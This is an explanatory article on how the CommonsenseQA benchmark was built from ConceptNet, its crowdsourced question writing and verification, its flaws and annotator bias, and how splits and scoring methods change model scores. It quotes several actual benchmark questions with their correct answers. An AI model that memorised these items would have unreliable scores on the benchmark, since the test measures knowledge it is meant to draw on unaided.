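# CommonsenseQA: how the benchmark was built from ConceptNet and what its scores measure

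## The benchmark and the knowledge graph behind it

CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge for language models, with 12,247 questions and five options per question. In *COMMONSENSEQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2019) wanted questions that were easy for people but hard for the language software of the time. They paid crowd workers to write the questions from entries in ConceptNet, a public graph that links everyday concepts by labelled relations.

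One question is "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, stream and bottom, and the correct answer is bridge. The question comes with no passage, so a model has to rely on what it learned beforehand. Word association favours waterfall because the question mentions falling water, but a person would get wet standing in a waterfall, in a stream or at the bottom of a river. A valley is dry enough, but standing in one is not standing "on a river".

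The usual score is accuracy, the proportion of questions on which the model picks the option that the dataset counts as correct. Random guessing gives 20%, so a score of 30% is only 10 percentage points above chance. Talmor and colleagues measured human accuracy at 88.9%.

Fine-tuning a language model on CommonsenseQA means training it further on the benchmark's own training questions before testing it. Prompting means giving a model the questions as text without training it on them, with or without a few worked examples. Chain of thought means having the model write out its reasoning before it answers, rather than giving only its chosen option. Scores from fine-tuning and from prompting are hard to compare, because a fine-tuned model has trained on nearly 9,800 questions and can learn from them how these crowd workers phrase a question and which sort of option they tend to make correct.

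### Commonsense knowledge and reporting bias

Talmor and colleagues describe common sense as the background knowledge of spatial relations, causes and effects, scientific facts, and social conventions that people bring to a question, but they don't define it formally. Their example is "Where was Simon when he heard the lawn mower?" A person infers that the mower was close to Simon, and probably outdoors at street level, though the question states none of this.

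Liu and Singh (2004), who helped build ConceptNet, point out in *ConceptNet* that "common sense" ordinarily means good judgement, but artificial intelligence researchers use it to mean the millions of basic facts that most people know. For example, lemons are sour, you usually have to turn the doorknob to open a door, and people may be unhappy with you if you forget their birthday. CommonsenseQA tests common sense in the researchers' sense, so a high score is not evidence of good judgement.

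Knowledge of this kind is hard for any system to learn from text, because writers leave it out. In *ConceptNet 3* (2007), Havasi, Speer and Alonso gave the example of someone who says "I bought groceries". The speaker is unlikely to add that money changed hands unless something about the payment was surprising. The resulting gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias.

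In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme measured the gap between how often text mentions things and how common they are. They used counts of phrases in a Google collection drawn from about a trillion words of web text, along with the output of KNEXT, a program that extracts general statements from sources such as books, news, blogs and Wikipedia. KNEXT had extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. In the web text, "murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times, and people were described as late fifteen times as often as on time.

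Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. People say as much as the listener needs and no more, a principle the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They also write about what interests them, so plane crashes get more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle travel is far more dangerous per mile.

Talmor and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that their questions need knowledge that is trivial for people but seldom stated outright on the web. They also tested it by collecting 500 snippets of Google search results for each question and giving them to a reading-comprehension model. The model reached only 32.0% accuracy, about the same as comparable models without snippets. This is weak evidence, since a better model might have got more out of the same snippets.

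Gordon and Van Durme themselves also give a reason to doubt the strong version of the claim, which is that text can presuppose a fact without ever stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. So although reporting bias makes everyday facts rare and skewed in text, a system that can use indirect evidence from enough sentences may still recover many of them. BERT-large, a Google language model from 2018, scored 55.9% after fine-tuning and without snippets, well above chance. Talmor and colleagues took this as a sign that language models store a good deal of commonsense information.

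### Earlier tests of common sense

Researchers already had tests of common sense in 2018, but the careful ones were small. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program reads pairs of nearly identical sentences and works out which noun a pronoun refers to. Good items are difficult to write, and the collection had 150 of them, so one lucky guess raised a score by two thirds of a percentage point. In the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, or COPA, a program reads a premise and picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. COPA had 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing, which left very little to train on.

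Crowdsourcing made larger tests possible, but these turned out to be easy for models. In the Story Cloze Test, a program chooses the sensible ending for a short story, and models did well by looking only at the endings. In SWAG, a large set from 2018, a program reads a description of an event and chooses what happens next. Fine-tuned language models had already reached human level on it by the time Talmor and colleagues wrote their paper.

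A new test therefore needed thousands of items whose wrong answers were plausible enough that a program could not immediately rule them out. ConceptNet could supply both right and wrong answers because it lists many concepts that have the same relation to a given concept.

### Where ConceptNet comes from

ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project started at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, according to ConceptNet's home page. Cyc, an older project, had employed specialists since 1984 to enter commonsense facts by hand in a logical language. Open Mind Common Sense asked the public instead, on the theory that even children have this knowledge. Volunteers completed sentences such as "A knife is used for ..." on a website. By 2004, more than 14,000 people had contributed over 700,000 English sentences.

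Liu and Singh describe how software turned these sentences into a graph. About fifty rules matched common sentence patterns to relations, so that a sentence of the form "X is part of Y" produced a PartOf link between X and Y. The software then corrected spelling and removed articles, tenses and plurals, which made "apples" and "an apple" the same concept. It also merged duplicates and counted how often volunteers had entered the same fact. Each result was a triple made up of a concept, a relation and a second concept. The 2004 version had 1.6 million triples, but about 1.25 million of them were generic associations, such as the one between bad breath and mint, and only around 400,000 had a specific relation.

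Later versions of ConceptNet added data from other sources. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes the release that the CommonsenseQA paper cites. That release combined the volunteers' sentences with the dictionary Wiktionary, the lexical database WordNet, a Japanese dictionary, parts of Cyc and of DBPedia (facts from Wikipedia's infoboxes), and the output of online word games whose players supplied common knowledge. It had over 21 million triples, 18.1 million of them from Wiktionary. Speer and colleagues say much of ConceptNet's character still comes from the volunteers and the games, because these express relations such as what a thing is for or what it is part of.

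Talmor and colleagues counted 32 million triples in ConceptNet, but most of it is dictionary material in dozens of languages. After they removed entries that were not in English, too long or too vague, 236,208 triples remained, less than 1% of the total. Liu and Singh quote an old guess by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, that common sense amounts to 30 or 60 million things. The 32 million figure is not comparable to that guess because it includes so much dictionary material.

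### What a triple looks like

Speer and colleagues list 36 core relations. The four that produced most of CommonsenseQA, with examples from ConceptNet's *Relations* documentation page, are AtLocation (butter, refrigerator), Causes (exercise, sweat), CapableOf (knife, cut) and Antonym (hot, cold). Others cover purpose (UsedFor), preconditions (HasPrerequisite), steps within an event (HasSubevent) and category membership (IsA). RelatedTo is the catch-all for pairs whose connection the software could not identify.

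Every triple also has a weight. The four triples below come from version 5.8, released in 2020, and all originated with Open Mind Common Sense volunteers.

| Triple | Weight | Volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a bicycle, AtLocation, the garage) | 7.48 | 15 |
| (leather, IsA, a material) | 4.9 | 7 |
| (a farmer, CapableOf, farm corn) | 2.83 | 3 |
| (fixing a computer, HasSubevent, breaking the computer) | 1.0 | 1 |

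The last one is doubtful because breaking a computer is not a normal step in fixing it, though repairs do sometimes go wrong and the volunteer may have been joking. A worse entry in the same ConceptNet list makes "a property of a gate" a kind of "a jar", presumably because somebody meant that a gate can be ajar.

In ConceptNet's location entries, as in the bicycle example, the thing comes first and the place second. Talmor and colleagues instead start with the concept that the question must mention. The entry for the river question is therefore (river, AtLocation, waterfall), which, read literally, places the river at the waterfall. This did little harm, because the crowd workers saw the concepts but not the relation.

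ConceptNet gives a triple a higher weight if several people or several sources supply it, as lead developer Robyn Speer explained in reply to a question on the project's mailing list (Quan Liu, 2015, *Can anyone tell me the meaning of the weight value in ConceptNet?*). The developers set the starting value for each source by hand, and the FAQ on ConceptNet's wiki describes these values as "made-up numbers" that serve as a rough guide to trust. A weight of 1.0 on a volunteer triple typically means that one person entered it once. None of the filters that Talmor and colleagues describe uses the weight, so a triple supplied by one volunteer could enter their pool on the same terms as one supplied by fifteen.

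Havasi and colleagues report a 2002 study in which human judges rated a random sample of the volunteers' statements. The judges found three quarters of them largely true, and 84% common enough that someone would know them by high school. The study predates the cleaning of the data and the merging of other sources, so its figures are only a rough guide to the graph that the benchmark drew on. Still, the crowd workers who wrote the questions probably had to filter out some bad entries.

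### What the graph leaves out

A triple records that two concepts are usually related in a certain way. Liu and Singh call such knowledge defeasible, meaning that it is often but not always true, as with the claim that falling off a bicycle leads to getting hurt. A triple cannot hold exceptions, conditions, quantities or a third concept, and according to a post on the project's blog, ConceptNet's edges "appear with no context". Most words also have a single entry whatever their meaning, so in version 5.5 facts about lead the metal and facts about taking the lead can share an entry.

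The more serious gap for a multiple-choice test is that ConceptNet records little about what is false. It has only a few negative relations, such as NotCapableOf and NotUsedFor, and according to its FAQ, facts will always be missing. If the graph has no link between a concept and an option, the option may be wrong, or it may be right but no volunteer entered it. ConceptNet can therefore be used to suggest answers, but not to establish that the other options are wrong.

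The river question shows how much this left to the crowd workers. In ConceptNet, waterfall, bridge and valley all have the same AtLocation link to river, so those three triples don't make any one of them a better answer. The worker who wrote the question added the requirement to see falling water and stay dry, and judged that only a bridge meets it.

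## Building the questions, step by step

Talmor and colleagues turned ConceptNet into a test in five steps. They filtered the triples by rule and grouped the rest in threes. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the questions, add more wrong answers and check the results. This process produced the question about watching falling water on a river and two related questions, whose answers are waterfall and valley.

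### Filtering the triples

Most of ConceptNet is unsuitable for an English quiz, so Talmor and colleagues began by discarding triples. They dropped general relations such as RelatedTo, which gives a writer little to ask about. They also dropped relations that language researchers had already studied closely, such as IsA. In the first version of the paper, from November 2018, they gave a slightly different reason for dropping these, that programs should find them easy. Twenty-two relations remained.

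Next, the researchers removed any triple containing a concept that was not in English or was longer than four words. This kept the answer options short, and the average answer in the finished test is 1.5 words long.

The last filter removed pairs of concepts with nearly the same spelling, measured by edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. Talmor and colleagues don't give the cut-off. The filter was probably needed because a program could otherwise pick an option by matching letters, for example choosing "farm" when the question has to mention a farmer.

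These filters left 236,208 triples. In each one, the question has to mention the question concept, and the answer concept becomes an answer option. The river triples pass all the filters because their answer concepts are short English words that look nothing like "river", and AtLocation is one of the 22 relations.

### Grouping answers that share a relation

A multiple-choice question also needs distractors, the wrong options. Talmor and colleagues rejected the easy method of drawing them at random from ConceptNet because surface clues would give the answer away. In a question about a river, for example, the answer "bridge" would stand out next to "happiness" and "stapler".

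Talmor and colleagues grouped the triples into question sets, each with one question concept and three answer concepts that all have the same relation to it. For example, one set groups river with waterfall, bridge and valley. Each answer concept is the right answer to one question and a distractor in the other two. This produced about 43,000 question sets, which use some 130,000 triples. Talmor and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 106,000, but many probably dropped out because a concept with only one or two answers under a given relation cannot fill a set.

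All three options have the same relation to river, so a program cannot find the answer by checking which one is linked to it. This makes the test hard, but it also creates the test's main weakness, because only the wording of the question can rule out the two wrong options.

This is harder for some relations than for others. Opposites of the same word tend to mean the same thing, so sets built from the Antonym relation are full of near-synonyms. *VarBench* (2024), which rewrites benchmark questions with changeable parts, lists 29 defective questions, including one about a film that seemed fragile. The test-taker has to choose "indestructible" over "durable", "undestroyable" and "unbreakable".

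AtLocation causes a different problem because places lie inside other places. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, with "child's room" as the correct answer and "own home" among the distractors. Both answers are true, so the test-taker has to work out that the writer wanted the more specific place.

Talmor and colleagues found this pattern when they examined 100 questions from the development set, the 1,221 questions with public answers that researchers use to tune and compare models. In 31 of the 100, the correct answer was more specific than one of the distractors, and BERT-large got only 35.4% of those right. Some of these errors are weak evidence that a model lacks common sense, because a model that answers "own home" has not misunderstood where toy cars are found.

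### Writing the questions

For each question set, a worker saw the question concept and the three answer concepts, but not the relation. The worker had to write three questions, each containing the question concept and each with a different answer concept as its only correct answer. For the river, one worker wrote the following three questions.

The question for "waterfall" asks where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. The sunny day rules out rain, which would also fill the cup on a bridge or in a valley. The question for "bridge" asks where you could see water fall without getting wet. In the question for "valley", the speaker is crossing the river with wet feet but a dry body, and asks where they are. A waterfall would soak the whole body and a bridge would keep the feet dry, so "valley" is the answer by elimination, though few people would think of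 it unprompted.

Talmor and colleagues designed the task to make workers add facts like these, about cups, rain and wet feet. The more a question depends on the added facts, the less it tests whether a model has stored the original triple.

The workers also had instructions to vary their language and avoid words strongly connected to the answer. For example, a question whose answer is "door" should not contain "open". Talmor and colleagues accepted a writer only if at least 75% of their questions passed the later check by other workers.

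The ban on giveaway words only partly worked. Of the 100 development questions that Talmor and colleagues examined, 35 contained surface clues to the correct answer. For example, the answer to a question about what people have a good sense of if they laugh after a surprise is "humor", which completes a stock phrase. BERT-large got 77.7% of the questions with surface clues right.

In another 23 of the 100, the correct answer had to meet two conditions and a distractor met only one. The river question about falling water has this form. Another example asks what you can use to store a book while travelling, with "suitcase" as the answer and "library of congress" as a distractor. BERT-large scored 23.8% on such questions, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the questions closest to the intended design were much harder for BERT-large than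 the average question in the test.

### Adding two more distractors

In the first version of the dataset, each question had only the three options from its question set, so random guessing would get 33% right. For the published version, Talmor and colleagues asked workers to add two distractors to each question. Workers picked one from the other ConceptNet concepts with the same relation to the question concept, and made up the other. The made-up one was supposed to seem plausible or related to the question but be easy for a person to dismiss. The river questions ended up with these options.

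| The question asks about | Correct answer | Distractors from the set | Distractor picked from ConceptNet | Invented distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| filling an upright cup | waterfall | bridge, valley | pebble | mountain |
| seeing water fall and staying dry | bridge | waterfall, valley | stream | bottom |
| crossing with wet feet and a dry body | valley | waterfall, bridge | bank | island |

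The quality of these additions varies. "Pebble" has the right relation, since pebbles are found at rivers just as waterfalls are, but it is an implausible answer to a "where" question. "Island" may be too plausible for a wrong answer. Someone who has waded halfway across a river and stopped on an island also has wet feet and a dry body, and the question gives no firm reason to prefer "valley".

Some of the other examples on the dataset's website are easier to dismiss. In one, Talmor and colleagues list five options for why people read gossip magazines: "entertained", "get information", "learn", "improve know how" and "lawyer told to". The last was almost certainly made up. "Get information" is a real reason, so a test-taker has to guess that the writer thought "entertained" was the better answer.

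Four of the five options are neighbours of the question concept in ConceptNet, but the invented distractor need not be. A note on Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* warns that a model with access to the graph might therefore be able to rule it out.

GPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, scored 54.8% after fine-tuning on the three-option version of the test and 45.5% on the five-option version. Blind guessing succeeds less often with five options, which could account for nearly all of the drop. If we assume that a model knows the answer to some share of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, GPT's scores correspond to knowing about 32% of the answers in both versions.

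By this rough calculation, the new distractors had about the same effect as giving two extra options to a model that was already guessing. The two versions also differ in other ways, including their questions and the number available for training, so comparing them can't show how tempting the extra distractors were.

### Verifying the questions

A separate group of workers checked the finished questions, with two verifiers per question. Each verifier either chose an answer or marked the question as unanswerable. Talmor and colleagues kept a question if at least one of its verifiers chose the answer the writer intended, and discarded the other 15%.

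The rule is weak because a nonsensical question often passes by chance. If both verifiers guess at random among the five options, each misses the intended answer with probability 4/5. Both miss it 64% of the time, so the question passes the other 36%. More generally, if each verifier independently picks the intended answer with probability *p*, the question passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The table compares this with a stricter rule that requires both verifiers to be right.

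| Type of question | Chance that one verifier picks the intended answer | Passes if one of two is right | Passes if both are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsensical, verifiers guess | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Two equally good answers | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Clear, with occasional slips | 90% | 99% | 81% |

The 36% applies only when verifiers guess instead of marking the question as unanswerable, so careful verifiers would let fewer nonsensical questions through. The middle row is more worrying for this dataset because the construction method tends to produce questions with two good answers. Verifiers have no reason to mark these as unanswerable, and three quarters of these questions would pass.

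But the strict rule would discard 19% of the clear questions. Talmor and colleagues were paying for every question and wanted a large dataset, so a lenient rule made some sense. Adding a third verifier and taking a majority vote would have been a middle course, passing a nonsensical question about 10% of the time and a clear one about 97% of the time.

The 15% loss gives a rough idea of how many bad questions passed the check. If verifiers guess blindly on bad questions and pick the intended answer 95% of the time on good ones, a 15% loss implies that about 23% of the questions were bad as written, and that around one in ten of those that passed were still bad. These assumptions are crude and the true figure could be well above or below that, but this kind of check was unlikely to catch most errors in the answer key.

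It is also unclear how many options the verifiers saw. Talmor and colleagues describe the extra distractors before they describe the verification, which suggests five. However, they had already reported losing 15% of the questions in the first version, when questions had three options, and they don't say whether questions carried over from that version were checked again. With three options, two verifiers guessing at random would let a bad question through 56% of the time.

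### From 16,242 questions to 12,102

Workers wrote 16,242 questions for the published version, equivalent to 5,414 complete question sets, or about one in eight of those available. Talmor and colleagues kept 12,247 questions. Verification removed roughly 2,440 of the 3,995 lost questions, and Talmor and colleagues do not break down the remaining 1,560 or so.

The first version had an additional filter to remove questions that were too easy to solve by association. For each question and each of its options, Talmor and colleagues ran a Google search and counted how often the option appeared in the results. They discarded the question if the correct answer appeared much more often in its own results than the distractors did in theirs.

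| | First version (November 2018) | Published version (2019) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options per question | 3 | 5 |
| Questions written | 14,991 | 16,242 |
| Lost in verification (15%) | about 2,250 | about 2,440 |
| Lost in the search filter | 2,988 | no such filter described |
| Other losses | about 250 | about 1,560 |
| Questions kept | 9,500 | 12,247 |

The published paper doesn't describe the search filter or explain its absence, but tests in the first version suggest a reason. The filter did find questions that a model could answer from search results. A reading-comprehension model with access to search results scored 66.3% on the questions the filter removed and 41.6% on those that remained. But GPT, which had no search results to read, scored 60.3% on the development set without the removed questions and 60.5% with them. The filter therefore removed almost a quarter of the verified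 questions with almost no effect on the strongest model's score.

Talmor and colleagues put the total cost at $0.33 per question, or about $4,000 for the whole dataset. They gave the same cost per question for the first version, when workers did not yet have to add two distractors to each question. The 15% verification loss and the number of writers are also the same in both versions, although the published one has 2,747 more questions. They may have carried these figures over without recalculating them, so it's best to treat them as approximate.

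The public release has 12,102 questions, 145 fewer than the paper reports, and comes with no explanation for the difference. It is split into 9,741 training, 1,221 development and 1,140 test questions.

According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"*, each record contains an identifier, the question, the question concept, five lettered options and the letter of the correct answer. The question in the sample record is about what sanctions did to a school's efforts to change. Its question concept is "punishing", the options are "ignore", "enforce", "authoritarian", "yell at" and "avoid", and the correct answer is "ignore".

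These records do not include the source relation, the writer, the verifiers' choices or a label for the invented distractor. Readers therefore can't tell from the release whether both verifiers agreed on a question, and they have to look up the concepts in ConceptNet again to find the source relation.

### Replacing the distractors with random ones

Talmor and colleagues tested whether their distractors made the questions harder. In the SANITY mode, they replaced all four distractors of each question with random ConceptNet concepts and scored the models again. They expected any reasonable model to do much better, and the models they had trained on CommonsenseQA did.

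| Model | Accuracy with the real distractors | Accuracy with random distractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 55.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 45.5% | 87.2% |
| Averaged word vectors, trained on the questions | 31.5% | 74.8% |
| An older language model, not trained on the questions | 26.1% | 39.6% |

BERT-large gained 36.4 points when the distractors were random. The result for averaged word vectors is perhaps more telling. This model represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in ordinary text, then averages the numbers over the whole question and over each option. It ignores word order, so it cannot tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It still answered three quarters of the questions correctly with random distractors, but less than a third with the real ones. If Talmor and colleagues had drawn distractors at random,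 a model could have solved most of the questions by matching topics.

Talmor and colleagues replaced the distractors from the question set, the extra one from ConceptNet and the invented one at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores how much each type contributed to the models' errors.

The reason for the difficulty is also unclear. A distractor with the same relation to the question concept as the correct answer can be hard to reject because rejecting it takes knowledge, or because it is also a reasonable answer. Random distractors are rarely reasonable answers, so switching to them removes both problems at once. People scored 88.9% with the real distractors, which suggests that ambiguity explains the smaller part of the 36-point gap. But a person who sees two good answers may still pick the intended one because they share the question writer's habits.

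### Which relations the questions come from

Almost half of the questions come from location triples. Talmor and colleagues list the ten most common relations, with each one's share of the questions and an example.

| Relation | Share of questions | What the example asks | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtLocation | 47.3% | where you would not want a fox | hen house |
| Causes | 17.3% | what someone hopes for from seeing a play | being entertained |
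| CapableOf | 9.4% | why flowers might go in a room with dirty gym socks | smell good |
| Antonym | 8.5% | what kind of trip might make up for a very bad flight | first class |
| HasSubevent | 3.6% | how a person starts to attract a mate | kiss |
| HasPrerequisite | 3.3% | what to do before a tilted drink spills | open mouth |
| CausesDesire | 2.1% | what parents encourage bored children to do | read book |
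| Desires | 1.7% | what all humans want to feel at home | feel comfortable |
| PartOf | 1.6% | what to wear for protection from a cannon | body armor |
| HasProperty | 1.2% | a reason to pay a television bill | legal |

The top four relations produced 82.5% of the questions, and the twelve relations outside the table together produced 4%. Talmor and colleagues don't say how they chose which of the 43,000 question sets to give to the workers, so it's hard to know whether AtLocation dominates because ConceptNet has so many locations or because of how they sampled.

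The questions are also spread unevenly across the question concepts. The 2,254 concepts have an average of 5.4 questions each, but "person" accounts for 3.1% of the questions, "people" for 2.0% and "human" for 0.7%, so about 700 questions start from three words with nearly the same meaning.

Still, the question writers never saw the relation, so it is a poor guide to what a question asks. "What do audiences clap for?" comes from an AtLocation triple, presumably because an audience is found in places such as a theatre, but it asks about the social convention of applause. The cannon question comes from PartOf and is about protection. The fox question does concern a place, but it asks where the fox would be unwelcome, which an AtLocation triple doesn't record. The 47.3% is therefore not the share of questions that test spatial knowledge. When Talmor and colleagues labelled 100 questions by the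 skills people need to answer them, 41% involved spatial knowledge, and most needed more than one skill.

Some questions also require knowledge that ConceptNet doesn't contain. *CommonsenseVIS* (2023) describes a tool for inspecting how language models handle commonsense questions. For the paper, a language-processing expert reviewed 100 CommonsenseQA questions and judged that ConceptNet held the knowledge needed for 91 of them. Two of the other nine ask what the potato might be the official vegetable of, with "Maryland" as the correct answer, and which city has the newest baseball stadium.

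The 91 reflects only the triples that the tool's search retrieved, and ConceptNet may contain others. For example, the tool found no connection between potato and Maryland, although the construction method should guarantee a link between the question concept and the answer. The stadium question is a clearer case of drift, since a triple can link a stadium to a city but cannot record that the stadium is the newest one.

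### A few writers wrote most of the questions

Talmor and colleagues report that 122 workers wrote questions and that ten of them wrote more than 85% of the total. Those ten averaged over 1,000 questions each, while the other 112 averaged about 16. Talmor and colleagues do not explain the imbalance. The rule that 75% of a writer's questions had to pass verification may have contributed, since it shut out workers who found the task difficult.

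The same paper presents the questions as linguistically varied. Only 44% begin with a question word such as "what" or "where", 7% use "if" to pose a hypothetical, and about 5% use a first name to tell a small story. With so few main writers, though, some of that variety may come from a few people's habits. If one worker often begins with a first name and another often uses hypotheticals, the dataset will look varied even though each worker's questions are predictable.

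*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether a model could take advantage of such habits. Berant was one of the creators of CommonsenseQA, and Alon Talmor gave the team the records of who had written which question. Their data had 11,096 questions by 132 writers (the CommonsenseQA paper reports 122), and the five most productive writers had written about 70% of the questions. The team ran several experiments with BERT-base, a smaller model than BERT-large.

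In one of them, they trained BERT-base to identify the writer from the question, choosing among the five most productive writers and a sixth category for everybody else. They measured its performance with F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The scores for the five writers were between 0.76 and 0.91, so the main writers have recognisable styles.

A recognisable style doesn't help a model unless it is also connected to the answers. When Geva and colleagues added the writer's identity to each question, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that gain could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12). They then removed all of one writer's questions from the training data and tested the model on them. Accuracy differed from that on a random division of the same size by −3.8 to +7.7 points, depending on the writer. For groups of five minor writers, the differences ranged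 from −9.5 to +6.5 points, but these results show little because each group had only about 40 to 100 questions and accuracy varied so much between runs.

Geva and colleagues returned 10%, 20% or 30% of a writer's questions to the training data, keeping the amount of training data constant, and tested the model on that writer's remaining questions. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five main writers. The researchers concluded that the questions weren't hard in themselves and that the model had learned from each writer's way of writing.

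Each writer produced questions in sets of three about the same concept, so returning some of a writer's questions to the training data also exposes the model to sister questions with the same answer concepts. This exposure is a possible alternative explanation, but sister questions seem to lower models' scores. Talmor and colleagues divided the dataset in two ways, once at random and once so that no question concept appeared in more than one part. Trained models scored about five points lower on average with the random division, where BERT-large scored 55.9%, compared with 63.6% on the other.

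Talmor and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned to connect "river" with "waterfall" struggles with a river question whose answer is "bridge". They made the random split the official one because it was harder.

Neither division keeps each writer's questions in one part of the data. The random division puts questions by the same ten people in the training, development and test data, so a fine-tuned model has been trained on the styles of the people who wrote its test questions. Geva and colleagues recommend that training and test questions come from different writers.

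## Running a model on CommonsenseQA

The choice of CommonsenseQA questions and the method of reading a model's answers can change its score by several points. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) scored Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, in five ways on the same 1,221 development questions. The results ranged from 69.9% to 74.2%.

### Versions and splits

The current version of the dataset, 1.11, has 12,102 questions with five answer options each. Tel-Aviv University has discontinued the leaderboard for version 1.0, which had three options per question. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, because guessing succeeds more often with three options.

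The loading script in Hugging Face's *commonsense qa* is labeled version 1.0.0, which can mislead because the script downloads the five-option questions.

Version 1.11 comes in two splits. The official one is the random split, and the answers to its 1,140 test questions are unpublished. The question concept split, which the website calls the "question token split", keeps all the questions about a concept in the same part of the data. Models trained on the benchmark score higher on this split.

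| Model | Trained on CommonsenseQA | Random split | Question concept split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | yes | 55.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT | yes | 45.5% | 55.5% |
| ESIM, an older model that compares pairs of sentences | yes | 32.8% | 40.4% |
| Older language model | no | 26.1% | 26.0% |

In the last row of the table, a model with no training on the benchmark scored the same on both splits. This fits the suspicion of Talmor and colleagues that trained models memorise an answer for each question concept, since this model had not learned any such answers from the benchmark. But it scored barely above guessing, so its score might not have shown a difference in difficulty anyway.

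The choice of split should matter much less for prompted models because they don't train on the questions. For fine-tuned models, scores from the two splits need to be kept separate.

### The in-house split

The hidden test set is inconvenient for teams that want to run many experiments. According to Tel-Aviv University (2021), teams email their predictions to two of the benchmark's creators, who may score them once every two weeks. The creators also ask for a paper or short report before listing a result, and have stopped accepting systems that use ConceptNet.

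Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked around the delay when building *KagNet*, a system that reasons over ConceptNet, by setting aside 1,241 randomly chosen training questions as their own test set. This left 8,500 questions for training and the usual 1,221 for development. Later papers on combining language models with knowledge graphs used the same division, known as the in-house split.

In-house test scores tend to be lower than official ones. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021) reported in *QA-GNN* that one system scored 76.5% on the development set, 73.4% on the in-house test and 76.1% on the official hidden test. They also reported that RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, scored 68.7% on the in-house test without any graph. The official leaderboard lists RoBERTa at 72.1%.

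The smaller training set probably explains some of the gap. When Lin and colleagues doubled BERT-large's training data from 4,250 to 8,500 questions, its in-house test score rose by 6 points. At that rate, another 1,241 questions would add only about one point, so most of the gap has some other cause.

*Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* (2024) still reports scores on both the in-house and the official split. A reader who compares one paper's in-house score with another's official score could mistake a 3-point difference between test sets for progress.

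### Development scores and hidden test scores

Most scores now come from the development set because its answers are public. Gu and colleagues use a test set only if its answers are available, so they use the development set for CommonsenseQA. *VarBench* uses it for the same reason, and EvalScope, a toolkit for testing language models, uses it by default.

However, researchers also use the development set to tune their models, which inflates the score. The table shows fine-tuned systems with scores on both sets. The figures for GPT, BERT and KagNet come from Lin and colleagues. They took the test scores for GPT and BERT from the benchmark paper and leaderboard, so these two models' development and test scores may come from separate training runs. The figures for KEAR, a Microsoft system that looks up related text for each question, come from *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues,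 2021).

| System | Development set | Hidden test set | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 47.1% | 45.5% | 1.6 |
| BERT-base | 53.6% | 53.0% | 0.6 |
| BERT-large | 62.3% | 56.7% | 5.6 |
| KagNet | 64.5% | 58.9% | 5.6 |
| KEAR, best single model | 91.2% | 86.1% | 5.1 |
| KEAR, 39 models voting | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |

Xu and colleagues used the development set for nearly every choice. They trained each model for ten passes over the data and kept the version with the best development score. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and reported the best result. For the voting system, they trained 48 models, ranked them by development score and found that a vote among the top 39 scored best on that same set.

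A 5-point gap is probably too large to be explained by picking the best of many models, which favours those that got lucky on these particular questions. If 48 models were equally good and their luck were independent, the best would score about 1.8 points above the average. The real effect should be smaller, because the models all answer the same questions and their luck is therefore not independent. Ordinary chance is also an unlikely explanation, since two sets of this size would rarely differ by more than 2.6 points.

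The development set may be easier for strong models. RoBERTa-large scored 4.4 points higher on it than on the in-house test set, whose questions Lin and colleagues drew at random from the training data. But BERT-base scored almost the same on the development set and both test sets, so a difference in difficulty doesn't fully explain the gaps.

A tester who prompts a model without tuning anything on the development set avoids the selection problem. But the public answers may have been in the model's training data, and the development questions may be easier than the hidden test questions, so 87% on the development set may not be equivalent to 87% on the hidden test.

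### Scoring the text of the options

Fine-tuned models usually have an extra output layer that gives each option a score. Talmor and colleagues ran BERT once for each of the five options, with the question and that option as input, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. Each run included only one option, so the order of the options could not affect the result.

A prompted model has no such layer, so the tester needs another way to get an answer. A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, so in log-likelihood scoring the tester puts each option after the question and picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Talmor and colleagues did this in 2018 with an older language model. It scored 25.3% when they simply attached the option to the question, and 26.1% when they rephrased common types of question as statements, such as "Wall is usually next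 to a door".

Raw probabilities favour short and common answers. One development question asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, with the options "bank", "library", "department store", "mall" and "new york". "Department store" is at a disadvantage because the model must predict two words instead of one, and their probabilities multiply.

Testers correct for this by normalising the probabilities. They can divide the logarithm of an option's probability by its length in characters or tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). They can also divide the option's probability after the question by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. Suppose a model gives "library" a probability of 2% after the question and 1% after "Answer:" alone, and gives "bank" 1.5% and 0.2%. "Library" has the higher raw probability, but the question made "bank" 7.5 times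 as likely and "library" only twice as likely, so this method picks "bank".

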